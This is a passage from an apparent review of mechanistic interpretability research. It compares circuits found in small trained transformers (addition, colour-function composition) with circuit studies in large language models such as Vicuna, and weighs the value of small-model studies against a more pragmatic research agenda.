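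Small models also differ from one another in how they add. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Quirke and Barez found that transformers split multi-digit addition into parallel streams, one for each digit, and use different algorithms for different positions. This is closer to adding on paper than to what the modular networks do. The written format probably also has a large influence on how a model adds. A study of large models therefore has to choose which small model to compare them with.

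### Giving synthetic tasks to large models

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by giving a synthetic task to an existing large model. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this purpose called Generalized Associative Recall (GAR). In a typical item, John has an apple, Mary has a dog, and the model has to complete "So Mary has a kind of …" with "animal". To do this, it must find what Mary has and then its category. Other versions add a negation, ask for a yes-or-no answer, or replace the matching names with a relation such as a person's occupation.

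GAR has 384 tasks. GPT-4 averaged 71.5%, and every model scored below 40% on the hardest combinations. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Changing the word order while keeping the skill the same also affected performance, with a gap of 12% to 17% between the best and worst orders in four models.

Ni and colleagues looked for circuits in Vicuna-33B, an open language model with 60 layers. They used attribution patching, a faster approximation to causal patching, on eight tasks that the model solved well. They found that some attention heads were active for true statements and others for false ones.

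To test these heads, the researchers switched on the "true" heads and switched off the "false" heads when the correct answer was yes, and did the reverse when it was no. Accuracy rose by 17%, 14% and 6% in Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. The gain shows that the heads influence the model's answer, but not that the model could have done better by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to intervene. The same limit applies to their attempts to correct other heads' attention. Even a milder version, which used only attention patterns already present elsewhere in the model, required them to know which pattern was right.

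The "true" and "false" heads also carry information outside GAR's generated sentences. A small classifier given only the activity of four of these heads got 87% right on a standard dataset about whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Guessing would give 50%, and the full Vicuna-33B model got 97%. However, the model may not use the information in these heads for this task.

This approach sacrifices completeness. The researchers chose many of the steps in the search by hand, left minor branches out of their diagrams, and studied only tasks the model was good at. Nobody could check the resulting circuit against every possible input, as one can with a circuit for addition modulo 113.

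### Treating a small circuit as a hypothesis

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, started with a small model but presented its circuit as something for others to look for in large ones. Their transformer has two encoder and two decoder layers. Each prompt defines some colours and functions and then asks for a new combination. For example:

`A=red, B=blue, D=pink, B S D=pink blue pink`

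In the definition, pink is the colour of D, the third symbol, and blue is the colour of B, the first. S therefore gives the colours of the third, first and third symbols. In `A S B`, the third symbol is B and the first is A, so the answer is `blue red blue`.

The model got 94% of new prompts right, and Tang and colleagues traced the procedure it used through its attention heads. Some heads label each colour in the definition with its symbol's position there, and others label each colour with its symbol's position in the question. Another head matches the two labels and copies the colour to the output. The model doesn't need to represent what S means in general, and probes for the function's identity did no better than chance.

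The researchers then swapped the question positions of A and B inside the model. As they had predicted, the output head attended to the wrong colour, while a random shuffle of positions had no such systematic effect. But accuracy fell only to 76%. If the labelled path were the only one, the swap should have made nearly every answer that depended on it wrong. They attribute the remaining accuracy to other heads that do the same job. Consistent with this, removing any single head made little difference.

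The same types of head appeared in a second model with more layers and more complicated functions. However, writing `S A B` instead of `A S B` reduced accuracy to chance. The function had always come second in training, so the model had come to depend on an incidental detail of the notation.

Tang and colleagues leave open whether large language models contain a similar circuit. One test would be to give a large model the same prompts, swap the position information, and check whether its answers change as the small model's do. In the small model, the examples take labels from the question. Large language models usually process text from left to right, so this can't happen when the examples come before the question, as they usually do. A large model might still match positions in some other way, so a test should look for position matching in general rather than a copy of each head.

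### Is it worth studying small models?

The main argument for small models is that researchers can explain them almost completely and train them as often as they like. Zhong and colleagues could vary the attention and width of their networks and see when the mechanism changed. Barez and colleagues mention recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable, reproducible claims, and this is much easier with small models.

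Ramesh and colleagues say they aim to develop hypotheses about mechanisms in a controlled setting, which is a more modest goal than explaining large models directly. The study of months is a good example. Experiments on small networks suggested that Llama-3.1-8B would add on a 12-month circle, a prediction that was wrong but precise enough to test. They also correctly suggested looking for waves.

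Ni and colleagues, however, point out that conclusions from models trained from scratch on one task may not apply to existing language models. They also object that interpretability studies tend to use a single task, often one that even a small language model can do perfectly. Training conditions also differ. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained learned to add new pairs only with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or another form of regularisation. They were trained on a few thousand examples for up to 40,000 passes, and with enough data the long delay before generalisation disappeared. A language model learns addition alongside everything else, from text in which numbers are almost always decimal, which may be why its waves have periods such as 10 and 100. Training on a single task can also change how an existing model works, as fine-tuning on CLUTRR did.

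Nanda and colleagues acknowledged most of this in 2023. They wrote that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work, that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and that scaling up would probably require automated methods. They answered the objection by calling the study a proof of concept. But even a proof of concept would offer little hope for large models if networks trained on the same simple task learned unrelated circuits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give this as one reason the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza matters. Their results keep open the possibility that similar networks learn similar mechanisms, but only for modular addition.

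A different objection is that the effort could go elsewhere. In the 2025 post "A pragmatic vision for interpretability", Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for less emphasis on complete reverse-engineering. They wanted researchers to choose problems that matter for the safety of real models and to measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the eventual goal. Their argument carries some weight because Nanda was the lead author of the modular-addition study. Barez and colleagues contrast this pragmatic approach with an "ambitious" one that aims at complete mechanistic understanding, and they list misallocated resources among the field's risks.

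The post's argument is strongest against small-model studies that no one follows up in a large model. It is weaker when someone does, as Feucht and colleagues did, because researchers then save effort by learning from the small model what to look for. Their follow-up came three years after the original circuit, and no one has yet run a comparable test of Tang and colleagues' hypothesis.
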